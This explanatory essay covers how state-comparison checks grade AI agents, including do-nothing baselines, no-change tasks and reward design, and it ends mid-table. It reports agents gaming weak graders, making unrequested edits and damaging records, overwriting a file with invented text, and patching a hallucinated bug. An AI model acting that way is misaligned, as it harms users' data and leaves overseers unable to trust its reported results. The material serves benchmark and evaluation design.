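# Why checks that compare environment state before and after a run misjudge AI agents

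## How a before-and-after state check reaches its verdict

An AI agent is a language model that acts by using tools. The model writes a *tool call*, which is a request in a fixed format, for example to look up order 17. Ordinary software executes the call and returns a response. The model then writes another call or a message to the user, and the process repeats until the model stops. The calls act on an *environment*, such as a database, a file system, a calendar or a simulated copy of one. The environment's contents at a given moment are its *state*, and a stored copy of the state is a *snapshot*. A *trajectory* is the full record of the messages, tool calls and tool responses in a run.

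Evaluating an agent means deciding, often for thousands of runs, whether each one accomplished its task. A *state-delta check* automates this decision by examining how the environment's state changed between the start and end of the run. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates why state matters. A flight-booking agent can finish by announcing a booking, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

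Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, count the runs that pass. Training pipelines use the same kind of verdict as a learning signal. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) generated over 20,000 database tasks and used a state comparison to filter out example runs that ended in the wrong state. They later used it to supply the rewards for reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Their trained model solved 79.5% of the tasks in the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, up from 40.7% before training. A mistaken check can therefore distort a ranking and also cause training to reinforce whatever the check wrongly accepts.

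### One refund, step by step

For example, a small shop's database might have two tables. The orders table has one record per order, with its number, total and status. Order 17 has a total of $40 and the status "delivered". The refunds table has one record per refund, with a refund number, the order number, the amount and a free-text reason. At the start, it has no record for order 17. Two tools change the state. `create_refund` adds a record to the refunds table, and `set_status` overwrites an order's status. A customer writes in with a valid claim, and the agent's task is to refund order 17 exactly once.

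Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, published a benchmark that follows the full before-and-after procedure. Its 224 tasks run on replicas of four workplace services: Slack for messaging, Box for files, Linear for project tracking, and Google Calendar. The design treats each service as a function:

```
f : (r, S) → (S′, O)
```

A request r arrives while the service is in state S. The service moves to a new state S′ and returns an output O. The agent sees only r and O, whereas the check reads the states themselves. On order 17 the procedure goes like this:

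1. Seed the state. The evaluation software creates a fresh database from a template, so every run starts with order 17 delivered and not yet refunded. Agent-Diff gives each run its own separate area of the database, which keeps parallel runs from touching one another's records.
2. Take a snapshot of every table.
3. Run the agent. It looks up the order, reads the total, calls `create_refund` for $40 and calls `set_status` with "refunded". A run in Agent-Diff ends when the agent sends a completion marker, after 40 turns, or after eight minutes.
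4. Take a second snapshot.
5. Compute the *state diff*, the list of records added, deleted and modified between the two snapshots.
6. Test a set of assertions, written in advance, against that diff.

In Agent Diff's Python package, one call starts the run and takes the first snapshot, the agent then does its work, and a later call computes the differences.

### The diff and the assertions

For each table, Pysklo and colleagues define the three parts of the diff as follows:

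```
Δ_add = T_after ∖ T_before
Δ_del = T_before ∖ T_after
Δ_mod = {(x, x′) : x.pk = x′.pk and x ≠ x′}
```

T_before and T_after are the two snapshots of the table, and ∖ means "the records in the first set that are not in the second". The primary key, pk, is the field that identifies a record, such as the order number. A modified record is a pair consisting of the old version x and the new version x′, which have the same key but different contents.

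After a correct refund, Δ_add should contain the new refund record, Δ_mod should contain the "delivered" and "refunded" versions of order 17, and Δ_del should be empty. But if the formulas for Δ_add and Δ_del compare whole records, the "refunded" version also counts as added, because it is absent from the earlier snapshot, and the "delivered" version counts as deleted. A single status change then appears in all three lists. To prevent this, a program has to compare keys when it computes Δ_add and Δ_del, or remove the modified pairs from them afterwards.

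An assertion in Agent-Diff has four parts: the type of change, the table, conditions on the fields, and the number of records that should match. Two assertions are enough for the refund.

| Type of change | Table | Field conditions | Expected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| added | refunds | order number is 17, amount is 40 | 1 |
| updated | orders | order number is 17, status becomes "refunded" | 1 |

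The conditions can be looser than exact values, since the software's documentation, *Evaluation DSL*, lists ranges, substring matches and regular expressions among the permitted operators. The software also allows separate conditions on the old and new values of a changed field, so an assertion can require that the status changed from "delivered" to "refunded", not just that it ended as "refunded".

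Assertions alone would miss an agent that refunds order 17 correctly and also cancels order 18. Pysklo and colleagues close that gap with what they call a closed-world invariant. Every change in the diff must either match an assertion or involve only fields on an ignore list, such as an automatic "last updated" time. Any other insertion, deletion or modification counts as a side effect and fails the run, a rule that can also catch harmless changes the task's author did not foresee. The verdict is a product:

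```
Pass = clean × [every assertion holds]
```

The factor "clean" is 1 when the diff contains no unexplained change and 0 otherwise. The bracket is likewise 1 or 0.

The benchmark also reports a graded score, which counts the assertions that hold and multiplies the count by the same factor. An agent that creates the refund but forgets the status satisfies one of the two assertions and fails the task. If it also cancels order 18, its graded score drops to zero. The best model in the benchmark's main comparison, DeepSeek-v3.2, passed 76% of the tasks but had a graded score of 88.1 out of 100.

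### Four terms for right and wrong verdicts

A *postcondition* is a condition that the state must meet after an operation has had its full intended effect. For the refund, the postcondition is that the refunds table holds exactly one record for order 17, that this record is for $40, and that the order's status is "refunded".

An *idempotent operation* leaves the same state whether it is applied once or several times. Setting the status of order 17 to "refunded" is idempotent, but creating a refund is not, because a second call adds a second record and the customer receives $80. The task's words "exactly once" therefore matter when creating the refund.

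A *false pass* is a run the check accepts although the agent did not do the task properly. For example, if the agent refunds order 17 twice, a check that tests only the order's status still accepts the run. A *false fail* is a run the check rejects although the agent did the task, such as when the agent makes one correct refund but the check fails it over the wording of the reason field.

Anthropic illustrates the grading of customer-service agents with a refund task. The state check requires a ticket with the status "resolved" and a refund with the status "processed", but it doesn't specify how many refunds there should be. On its own, the check could wrongly pass an agent that paid the refund twice. The example also includes other graders, such as a limit of ten turns and a list of required tool calls, which includes an identity check and a refund of at most $100.

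### Comparing the final state with a reference

A *goal-state comparison* checks the final state against a reference final state that the task's author prepares in advance. It needs no snapshot from before the run. The best-known example is τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline and the agent under test acts as customer support. The simulated customer words its requests differently from run to run, but different conversations can lead to the same final database state, so the grader can ignore the wording.

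τ-bench compares databases and also checks that the agent gave the customer the required information. Its successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), kept both tests. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), which trains and tests agents on the newer benchmark, uses a refund to explain the database test. The order's final status, "refunded", must strictly match the reference. In the retail and airline tasks, a run must pass both tests to count as a success.

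The terminology in this field is loose. Zeng and colleagues call their check a "State-Diff", yet it compares the final state with a target state and is a goal-state comparison in the sense used here. Their measure of distance between two states is:

```
DIFF(a, b) = Σ over all tables T of |rows(T, a) △ rows(T, b)|
```

The sign △ means the rows found in only one of the two states, and the bars count them. A run succeeds if and only if the distance between its final state and the target is zero. The comparison leaves out fields such as automatic record numbers and timestamps, since these can differ between two equally good runs.

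At the start of the refund task the distance is 3: the old version of order 17, its new version, and the missing refund record. Creating the refund reduces the distance to 2, and changing the status then reduces it to 0. For training, Zeng and colleagues reward each step by the share of the original distance it removes, so the refund earns one third and the status change two thirds (ignoring a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). These weights reflect how the database stores the changes, although a customer would presumably consider the refund more important.

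Read literally, the formula can also miss violations of "exactly once". Suppose the agent creates two $40 refunds for order 17 with the same reason. Without their record numbers and timestamps, the two rows are identical, and a set contains identical rows only once. The distance is therefore zero and the double refund passes, though a program that counts copies would catch it.

Pysklo and colleagues object that τ-bench checks only the target state and not whether the agent modified something unrelated. This objection applies to a comparison limited to the records the task is about, but not to a comparison of complete databases, where a cancelled order 18 makes the final state differ from the reference. If all runs start from the same seed, two runs have the same complete diff exactly when they have the same complete final state, so neither method provides more information about the end result.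 In practice, the methods differ in how they specify the expected result. A reference database contains one value for every field of every record, while assertions fix only the fields they mention and leave the rest of a new record open.

A *unit test on the final state* is narrower than either: it is a small program that tests one condition after the agent has stopped. τ²-bench (Barres and colleagues) grades its telecom tasks only with such tests. In one, the agent helps a simulated customer repair a phone connection, and a function then tests whether the phone's service status is "connected". Coding benchmarks have long used a similar method. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix reported bugs in public software projects, and a fix passes if the tests that failed before now succeed and the tests that succeeded before still do. Parts of the final state that no test checks don't affect the verdict.

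The table shows the results of applying the three methods to four runs on order 17. The goal-state comparison covers the whole database, counts copies and includes the reason field. The unit test reads only the status of order 17.

| What the agent does | Diff with closed-world rule | Goal-state comparison | Unit test on status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds order 17 once | pass | pass | pass |
| Refunds order 17 twice | fail | fail | pass |
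| Refunds order 17 once and cancels order 18 | fail | fail | pass |
| Refunds order 17 once, with a differently worded reason | pass | fail | pass |

### Why designers chose the state

The older alternative is to compare the agent's tool calls with a reference sequence. This works well for a single request. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a question about the weather in New York, for which the grader expects one function call with one argument. Longer tasks have many correct routes. One agent may look up order 17 directly, while another finds the customer first and goes through the order history. Both make the same refund, but under strict matching only the agent that follows the reference route passes. Pysklo and colleagues call such matching brittle for this reason, and add that a matching sequence does not guarantee the intended change. For example, an agent can make the expected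 call to `create_refund` and get an error back.

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public ranking of how well models call tools, also moved toward checking state. According to Salesforce's announcement of an audio edition, the first version compared the syntax of calls, and the third introduced tasks of several turns and steps with state-based evaluation. The announcement still treats syntax comparison as the best method for zero-shot calls, which a model makes without worked examples.

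Another option is an *LLM judge*, a language model that decides from a trajectory or other evidence whether the agent completed the task. Pysklo and colleagues object that judges can give different verdicts on different readings and can favour style over correctness. Anthropic says judges are more flexible than code, but cost more and need calibration against human graders. Zeng and colleagues worry mainly about training, where an agent rewarded by a judge may learn to produce convincing conversations without producing the right state.

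Judges can still be useful for other tasks. Pysklo and colleagues used one to classify the errors in about 4,000 trajectories, but kept it out of the pass-or-fail verdict. For that verdict, they wanted a method that always returns the same answer from the same two snapshots. Comparing records does this with little computation, and a failed assertion also shows which record was wrong. But repeatability doesn't guarantee correctness, because a badly specified check will return the same wrong verdict on every run.

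### What the verdict takes for granted

A state comparison shows whether the observed change matches the expected one. Moving from there to "the agent did the task" takes five assumptions.

For the check to work, success has to change the state. If order 17 had already been refunded before the customer wrote in, the correct run would leave the database unchanged, and an agent that made no tool calls would pass. When building their telecom tasks, Barres and colleagues rule this out by using a program to confirm that the reference solution satisfies every assertion and that the task remains unsolved until the solution's last step.

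The snapshot has to include every effect that matters to the verdict. If the agent emails the refund confirmation to the wrong customer, the orders and refunds tables will not show the mistake. Agent-Diff leaves out internal side effects such as notifications, on the grounds that the agent cannot see them and its tasks do not depend on them. That is reasonable for those tasks, but not for a shop, where customers read the emails they are sent.

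The change also has to be final when the program reads it. In Agent-Diff's replicas, the code that handles a request performs the database operations and returns a response, so the record is normally in place before the agent's next step. A live payment service may queue the refund instead. A snapshot taken as soon as the agent stops could miss a refund that arrives a minute later, or include one that the bank later reverses.

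A fourth assumption is that the tools, the connection to the model and the underlying machine all work during the run. If the machine crashes before the call to `create_refund`, the diff is empty, just as it would be if the agent had forgotten the refund. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports that bugs sometimes interfere with an agent's ability to solve evaluation tasks, and that the pass rate alone could then underestimate what the agent can do. The institute increasingly analyses transcripts alongside success rates.

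Finally, the reference has to be right. Zeng and colleagues obtain their target states by executing a solution in the environment. This guarantees that the target is reachable under the database's own rules, but other end states might serve the customer equally well. Anthropic describes two failures of this kind. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests checked for it in one particular place. τ²-bench scored a flight-booking run by the model Claude Opus 4.5 as a failure, even though the model had found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the reference solution.

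## Tasks whose correct outcome is no change

Suppose the customer with order 17 asks for the $40, but a colleague already issued the refund yesterday. A good agent looks up the order, finds the refund record, tells the customer about it and leaves the database alone. This is a *no-change task*, a task whose correct outcome leaves the checked state as it was. Such tasks come in three kinds:

- *The goal already holds.* Order 17 already has its refund, or a user asks to switch on a setting that is on.
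- *The request must be refused.* The customer wants a refund that the shop's policy forbids.
- *Only an answer is wanted.* The customer asks on what date the shop refunded order 17.

Depending on the task, the agent may have to read a record, apply a policy to it, or report a value from it correctly. All three leave the database in the same state as a run in which the agent did nothing.

### Why two snapshots cannot settle the matter

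Call the starting state S₀ and the final state S_T. A check that reads only these two states is a function V(S₀, S_T), with the value 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Compare a careful agent with a *do-nothing agent*, a baseline that makes no tool call and returns an empty response:

```
careful agent:      S_T = S₀,  verdict V(S₀, S₀)
do-nothing agent:   S_T = S₀,  verdict V(S₀, S₀)
```

The state diff is empty in both runs, so the function receives the same input and must return the same verdict. More detailed assertions don't help, because the diff contains nothing for them to match. A reference final state doesn't help either, because here it is a copy of S₀.

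The designer can therefore only choose which error to make. Setting V(S₀, S₀) to 0 makes the check require a change, so it wrongly fails the careful agent, while setting it to 1 makes the check accept an empty diff, so it wrongly passes the agent that did nothing.

Requiring a change can also hide large differences between failures. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), which argues that agents should sometimes abstain, cites an observation that graders for web agents give the same score of zero to an agent that abstains and one that leaks the user's credit card.

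A check that requires an empty diff at least catches agents that act when they shouldn't. If the agent calls `create_refund` for order 17 a second time, the diff contains a new record and the run fails. But the check passes any agent that changes nothing, whether the agent investigated and decided not to act or did nothing at all.

A before-and-after check can also miss a needless write if the operation is idempotent. Suppose the agent calls `set_status` with "refunded" on an order that already has that status. The only trace may be a new "last updated" time, the kind of field that Pysklo and colleagues allow a task to ignore. Ignoring the field lets the run pass as if the agent had written nothing, while including it fails the run over a write that probably did no harm.

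### The do-nothing agent that outscored GPT-4o

τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, accepted the unchanged database. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, measured the consequence while compiling a checklist for benchmark designers. Their do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. For comparison, an agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had solved 35% of the airline tasks. Zhu, in *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a conference talk, made the same comparison with another OpenAI model, o3-mini-high, which also scored 35%.

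In one of τ-bench's airline tasks, a simulated customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent is supposed to look up the ticket and decline if it is non-refundable. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also passes the database test. The task also lists no information that the reply must contain, so an empty reply passes the second test.

The do-nothing agent also has the advantage of being perfectly consistent. τ-bench measures reliability with pass^k, the rate at which an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. Zhu and colleagues point out that the do-nothing agent's score stays at 38% for any k. An agent with an independent 35% chance of success on each attempt at every task would fall to about 1.5% at k = 4. Real agents' scores fall more slowly because they reliably succeed at some tasks.

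Requiring an answer helps only if the answer is hard to produce by accident. Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that dumps the whole database into its reply. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because the grader only searches the reply for the required text, which can be as short as "4". In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, the correct answer to some tasks is "N/A", and the language model that grades them accepts an empty reply. An agent that does nothing passes 4.4% of that benchmark.

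*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) confirms the diagnosis without calling any model, by replaying recorded τ-bench runs through the official scorer. A run that had passed scores 1 again, but it scores 0 if one database write has the wrong content. A run with a wrong required answer also scores 0. The scorer therefore catches these errors when a task requires a write or an answer. But an empty run passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks, because those tasks require neither. This is slightly below the 6% in the earlier test, which would be about seven tasks.

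The 38% figure is now out of date. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on a public agent leaderboard, reports that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies, and points readers to a version without them. Sierra, which publishes the benchmark, has since applied many fixes from users to the airline, retail and telecom tasks.

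The scoring rules have changed less. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), which documents two releases of the successor τ²-bench, reports that the March 2026 release scores 112 retail tasks with the database test and written assertions that a language model judges. Only 40 of those tasks have any assertions. The airline tasks keep the database and required-output tests, so an airline task that needs no write and lists no required output would still accept an unchanged database and an empty answer.

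### How the share of no-change tasks affects a ranking

Let q be the share of no-change tasks in a benchmark that accepts an empty diff. Let a be the rate at which an agent passes the tasks that need a change, and r the rate at which it passes the no-change tasks. Its score is:

```
score = (1 − q)·a + q·r
```

A do-nothing agent has a = 0 and r = 1, so it scores exactly q. On the original airline tasks, q was 0.38.

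Agents that behave very differently can get the same score, because the score combines a and r. With q at 0.38, an agent can reach 35% without completing any required changes if it leaves the database alone in 92% of the no-change tasks. Another agent can reach 35% by completing 56% of the required changes, even if it wrongly acts in every no-change task.

The share of tasks whose correct outcome is no change can also reverse the ranking of two agents. In a hypothetical example, agent A acts readily, sometimes when it shouldn't, while agent B often stops without acting.

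| Agent | Pass rate where a change is needed (a) | Pass rate on no-change tasks (r) | Score at q = 6% | Score at q = 38% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 49.4% | 46.2% |
| B | 30% | 90% | 33.6% | 52.8% |
| Do-nothing | 0% | 100% | 6.0% | 38.0% |

A leads by almost 16 points at the retail share of 6%, while B leads by more than 6 points at the airline share of 38%. The order changes at q = 2/7, or about 29%, although neither agent's behaviour has changed. B may deserve its lead if it stops because it has read the records and found that no action is needed, but not if it stops because it gets confused and gives up. The check returns the same verdicts in both cases.

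The same arithmetic matters for training. Suppose an agent gives up at the start of a random fraction p of its tasks. Its score changes by:

```
p · [ q·(1 − r) − (1 − q)·a ]
```

When the bracket is positive, giving up more often raises the score. At q = 0.38 and r = 0.4, the bracket is positive for any agent that completes fewer than about 37% of the required changes. A weak model trained on such a mixture could therefore earn more reward by learning to stop early than by continuing to try, at least until it can distinguish the two types of task.

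### How training pipelines handle the case

Several pipelines that generate training tasks avoid the problem by leaving out no-change tasks. *StateForge* (Fei, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that bases the reward on the state change. The software runs a reference sequence of tool calls, records the resulting state change as the target, and then has a task description written to fit it. The collection has 1,697 tasks in 544 environments, with an average of 69 tool calls per task.

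The reward compares *changed paths*. A path is a location in the state, such as the status field of order 17, and a newly added record counts as one path. The formula is:

```
R_goal = M / (N + U)
```

N is the number of paths that should change, and M is the number of those that changed to the correct value. U penalizes unexpected changes and grows with the number of values in an unexpected record.

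The ordinary refund of order 17 requires two changes, the new refund record and the new status, so N is 2. An agent that makes both correctly earns 2/2 = 1. If it creates the refund but doesn't update the status, it earns 1/2. If it creates two refunds, the second has no counterpart in the target. The record has four fields, so U is 4 and the reward drops to 2/6 = 1/3. An agent that does nothing earns 0/2 = 0, as it should for this task.

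If order 17 already has its refund, no path should change, so N and M are both 0. An agent that wrongly adds a refund gets 0/(0 + 4) = 0, but an agent that correctly leaves the database alone gets 0/0, which is undefined. Fei and colleagues restrict the formula to targets with at least one change. Their main text refers to an appendix for the convention on empty targets, but the appendix also defines the reward only for tasks that change the state. The gap doesn't affect their training, because they exclude candidate tasks with no net change.

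Setting R_goal to 1 when N and U are both 0, the obvious convention, would bring back the false pass. The total reward in StateForge is 0.9 times R_goal plus 0.1 times a format score, which depends mainly on the share of valid tool calls and is 0 for a run without any. A run that did nothing would therefore score 0.9, while a run that looked up the order and ended in the required format would score 1.0. But any well-formed call would add the same extra 0.1, including a lookup of an unrelated order.

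No-change steps can also be part of a longer task that changes the state. In one of StateForge's example tasks, the user asks the agent to remove Wi-Fi from a hotel's list of amenities and then restore it. The agent makes both calls and confirms that Wi-Fi is back on the list. An agent that skipped both calls would have left the same list behind, so the state reward does not show whether the agent carried out this part of the request.

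Tencent's Hy Frontier Team (2026), in *UI-Mate*, turns the exclusion into a formal rule. UI-Mate is an agent that operates desktop software by looking at screenshots. Each of its reinforcement-learning tasks comes with an initial state E₀, a reference completion state E*, and a program R that scores a state. Every task must satisfy:

```
R(E₀) = 0   and   R(E*) = 1
```

In a no-change task, E* equals E₀, so R would have to return both 0 and 1 for the same state, and the task cannot satisfy the rule. An earlier filter, which selects example runs for the model to imitate, also rejects infeasible tasks and tasks that the initial state already satisfies. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which generates customer-service tasks, includes a related prompt instruction that the user's corrective actions must not be no-ops (actions with no effect). In τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues require telecom tasks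 to remain unsolved until the last step of the reference solution, which also excludes no-change tasks.

There is a good reason for these rules, as a faulty environment in *EnvOpt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows. *EnvOpt* studies how well an AI coding agent can write training environments for a smaller model. In one environment from its baseline system, the model must use a qualification record to issue a permit. If the model makes no tool calls, no permit is issued, but the run still earns a reward of 0.2. This happens because an attestation that is part of the goal is already in place at the start, and the scoring program gives credit for it.

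GRPO, the training method in that study, makes this more harmful than a small bonus. It samples eight runs of each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight leave the state untouched, they all score 0.2, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from the task. Only 21.4% of the baseline's tasks produced any variation in reward within a group, compared with 58.5% for the study's improved system, though many of the uniform groups had other causes, such as tasks that were too easy. UI-Mate's rule would have rejected the permit task before training because its initial state scores 0.2, not 0.

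### What exclusion costs

Leaving out no-change tasks prevents agents from earning reward by doing nothing, but then training never rewards an agent for concluding that it has nothing to do. Penalties for side effects teach an agent not to touch order 18 while refunding order 17, but not to recognise that order 17 needs no refund.

ETH SRI, a computer science lab in Zurich, tested whether coding agents leave a program alone when it needs no fix. The researchers gave agents 235 bug reports, 100 from SWE-bench Verified and 135 from newer, less familiar projects, after the bugs had already been fixed. Agents could edit tests and documentation, but any meaningful change to the code counted as a failure.

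GLM-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at about 50%, while most of the other models stayed below 30%. An agent that did nothing would have scored 100%, so this test has the opposite bias to an ordinary coding benchmark. In the recorded runs, the better models usually tried to reproduce the bug first, whereas most of the others started editing immediately. All of these models are several releases old, and newer ones may make fewer unnecessary edits.

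The lab attributes the behaviour to training that rewards models for producing patches and not for concluding that none is needed. This fits how pipelines such as StateForge and UI-Mate select tasks, but the experiment did not vary the training data, so it cannot confirm the cause. StateForge's results offer some evidence against a simple version of the explanation. Its smaller model, trained without any empty targets, improved from 76% to 84% on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a gain of four tasks out of 50. The airline domain had many refusals in the original benchmark, but the overall score doesn't show how the model did on refusals or whether it looked anything up before refusing.

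Coding agents can write fairly economical fixes when a bug exists. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 7,660 runs in which agents solved their task. On average, about 11% of the code units in an agent's patch were unnecessary. On SWE-bench Verified, 11 of the 18 models left less unneeded code than the human developers had. However, all of these tasks needed a change, and an agent that writes economical fixes can still write one when there is no bug.

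A model can also become less restrained during training without anyone addressing it. Huang and colleagues describe a task in which a user asks to see the contents of a file. An earlier version of the model read the file and reported its contents. A later version overwrote the file with invented text before the user had said which file to open, and the evaluation failed the run. The coding agent in charge of the training data noticed that scores in this category had fallen, but it adjusted a different set of tasks, about inventories. This is a single case, but it shows that a state check can be useful on a task that only needs an answer.

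### Testing the repairs

The easiest fix is to run a do-nothing agent and publish its score. This takes no model calls and identifies every task that an empty run can pass. Zhu and colleagues include this baseline in their checklist, and only one of the ten benchmarks they assessed, GAIA, met the requirement. They illustrate good practice with BIRD, a benchmark of database queries on which a do-nothing agent scores 0%.

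Publishing the baseline doesn't correct the ranking, though, because subtracting q from every score, or rescaling so that the do-nothing agent gets zero, keeps the agents in the same order. Agent B would still be ahead of agent A at q = 38%. Readers need to see a and r separately to understand why. Even then, an agent may get a high r by doing nothing, and one trivial baseline may not be enough, as the agent that dumped the whole database showed.

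In a paired task, the designer writes one request and runs it from two initial states. In the first, order 17 has been delivered but not refunded. In the second, the refund already exists. The customer's message is the same in both, so the agent can find out what to do only by looking at the database. The pair counts as a success only if the agent passes both runs.

| Agent's behaviour | No refund yet | Refund already exists | Pair |
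|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | fail | pass | fail |
| Always refunds | pass | fail | fail |
| Looks first, then acts if needed | pass | pass | pass |

An agent that guesses, refunding with probability p regardless of the state, passes the pair with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. The benchmark has to score the pair as a unit, because if it averaged the individual runs, the do-nothing agent and the agent that always refunds would both score 50%.

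The method also works for the other two kinds of no-change task. An evaluator can pair a refundable ticket with a non-refundable one, or ask the same question of two databases that give different answers. The method requires the wrong action to leave a difference that the check detects, so it can fail for idempotent operations. If the task is only to set the status of order 17 to "refunded", an agent that always writes the status passes both runs, provided the check ignores the timestamp.

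ETH SRI's follow-up experiments show why tasks whose correct outcome is no change should be paired with tasks that need a change. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 mini to investigate whether the bug still existed, try to reproduce it, and fix it only if it could be reproduced, the model's success rate on already-fixed bugs rose from 24% to 77%, with no loss on ordinary bug-fixing tasks. The researchers then started from code in which an earlier agent had tried and failed to fix the bug. Asked to fix the issue or abstain if it was resolved, GPT-5.4 mini wrongly submitted an empty patch in 94% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%.

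At most 6% of GPT-5.4 mini's runs in the second situation can therefore have been correct. If the two situations count equally, its average is at most (77 + 6)/2, or 41.5%, whereas an agent that did nothing would average 50%. The comparison is rough because the two tests did not use exactly the same bugs. Still, most of the apparent gain in judgement seems to have been a greater readiness to stop whenever the code looked as if someone had already dealt with the bug.

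*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tests agents on bugs that are already resolved, partly resolved or new, and reports two rates for each agent. The *resolution rate* is the share of runs after which all the reference tests pass. The *abstention rate* is the share of patches that make no meaningful change to the code, which is correct for resolved bugs and incorrect for the others. The tests alone are not enough because, when a bug is already resolved, they pass after either an empty patch or a needless edit that doesn't break anything.

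Pairs show whether an agent's behaviour depends on the state, but they don't explain an individual run. To help explain one, the check can require evidence that the agent looked. It can require the final message to include a fact that the agent could only have found in the database, such as the date of the existing refund, or it can search the trajectory for a tool response containing the refund record. Unlike a required tool call, the second rule accepts any route to the record. *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, the website that accompanies the checklist by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, recommends measuring the process as well as the outcome.

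Tasks that require a change can need such evidence too. *Designing for Doubt* gives the example of a benchmark that scores agents by goal-state comparison. An agent that correctly guesses a missing record number gets the same score as one that checked the number first.

Rules about evidence can easily become too strict. In one environment that Huang and colleagues' improved system built, a user asks to cancel a booking but refers to it ambiguously. At first, the scoring program could reward an agent that guessed the right booking. A revision required the agent to ask for clarification and retrieve the invoice before cancelling, but it counted a message as a request for clarification only if it contained a question mark. A reviewing agent caught this, and the next version accepted requests such as "Please tell me which booking you mean."

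An agent can also investigate and then ignore what it finds. When ETH SRI told GPT-5.4 mini to reproduce the bug before patching, but did not mention the option of leaving the code alone, the model's success rate rose only from 24% to 30%. In another run, GLM-5 found that an earlier commit had already fixed the reported bug, but then hallucinated a different bug in unrelated code and submitted a change for it. A rule that only required evidence of investigation would have passed this run, while a check for unneeded code changes would have failed it.

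## What the comparison includes and leaves out

When a task does require a change, the verdict still depends on which parts of the database the check compares and what it compares them with. Three more details of the shop show why. Each refund record now has a destination, either the customer's card or store credit. The shop's policy allows both, and the customer with order 17 is happy with either. A customers table holds names and addresses. The shop's software also adds a row to an audit log whenever someone looks up or changes an order.

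A check on the final state can be written like this:

```
pass  ⇔  the final state agrees with at least one state in R on everything in F
```

The check compares a chosen set of tables and fields, and it accepts a chosen set of final states. Comparing more fields can only turn passes into fails, so a designer who does this to catch damage also risks failing good runs. Accepting more final states can only turn fails into passes, which risks passing bad runs.

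In each run below, the agent refunds $40 on order 17 once and updates the order's status. The narrow check reads only the order's status and the number and amount of its refunds. The broad check compares every table with a single reference state, which contains a refund to the card and one lookup in the audit log. The adjusted check compares everything except the audit log and accepts either destination for the refund.

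| What the agent does | Narrow | Broad | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds to the card after looking up the order twice | pass | fail | pass |
| Refunds to store credit | pass | fail | pass |
| Refunds to the card and overwrites a second customer's address | pass | fail | fail |

The narrow check wrongly passes the third run, and the broad check wrongly fails the first two. The adjusted check gets all three right, but it would miss an agent that deleted rows from the audit log to hide a mistake. A safer check would allow new rows in the log but no edits or deletions.

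### The checklist's items on matching states

The checklist for benchmark designers by Zhu and colleagues has three items on comparing states:

- *Accept every successful outcome.* The reference should include all the states that a successful run can produce. This guards against failing an agent that chose store credit because the reference has a card refund.
- *Compare what should stay the same as well as what should change.* This guards against passing an agent that also altered another customer's record. WebArena and OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer, both failed this item because their checks read only the parts of the state relevant to the task.
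- *Make the expected state hard to reach by accident.* It should involve enough variables or dependencies that a random or trivial change is unlikely to produce it. τ-bench failed this item because an agent could pass some tasks by doing nothing.

### Damage outside the compared fields

*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) measured how much a narrow check can miss. Its tasks come from EnterpriseOps-Gym, a simulated company system that uses hand-written database queries as checks. In one task, the agent should stop until an advisory board has approved a planned change to the company's systems. The queries read only two columns, which hold the status of a related incident and the status of the planned change.

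Three models damaged records in 20 of their 80 runs on this task. In 18 of those 20 runs, the agent left the planned change's status alone but edited something else, such as its description, its implementation plan or the incident's work notes. The built-in check scored all 18 as successes. Across all released runs of the task, a smaller share of the damaging runs left the status alone, 21 of 58. The check passed all 21 and failed the 37 that changed the status.

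Some of these edits may be less serious than the word "damage" suggests. A stray work note seems closer to an extra audit row than to an unapproved change. It counts as damage because Khurdi applies a closed-world rule, like Agent-Diff's, to the whole database. The severity scores are also crude because they depend on the type of operation, not on the number of records. In another task, an agent reassigned 189 cases that it should have left alone, and the run still received the lowest severity.

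A database's state includes more than the rows in its tables. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) also compares user roles, access rights, settings and metadata such as how long the database keeps its records. Suppose an agent refunds order 17 correctly but gives every employee permission to issue refunds. The orders and refunds tables would be correct, so a check that compared only those tables would miss the change in permissions.

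*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tests agents on 507 business tasks. It compares the backend's final state with a reference and reports the differences field by field. In the retail tasks, this comparison catches errors such as a duplicate support ticket or a missing compensation record.

Even a complete comparison finds damage only in the runs where it happens. In the development phase of Khurdi's study, 13 combinations of model and task produced damage at least once, but a single run of one of these combinations was clean 80% of the time on average.

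### Good lessons, wrong records

A check that reads only the agent's answer can miss these problems completely. In *Learning What to Change*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B as a tutor with a persistent workspace containing course files, reminders, a log of learning events and a profile of what the student has mastered. The model attempted each of 60 tasks three times.

| Result | Runs out of 180 |
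|---|---|
| Passed the content check | 169 |
| Passed the content check and all state and workflow checks | 92 |
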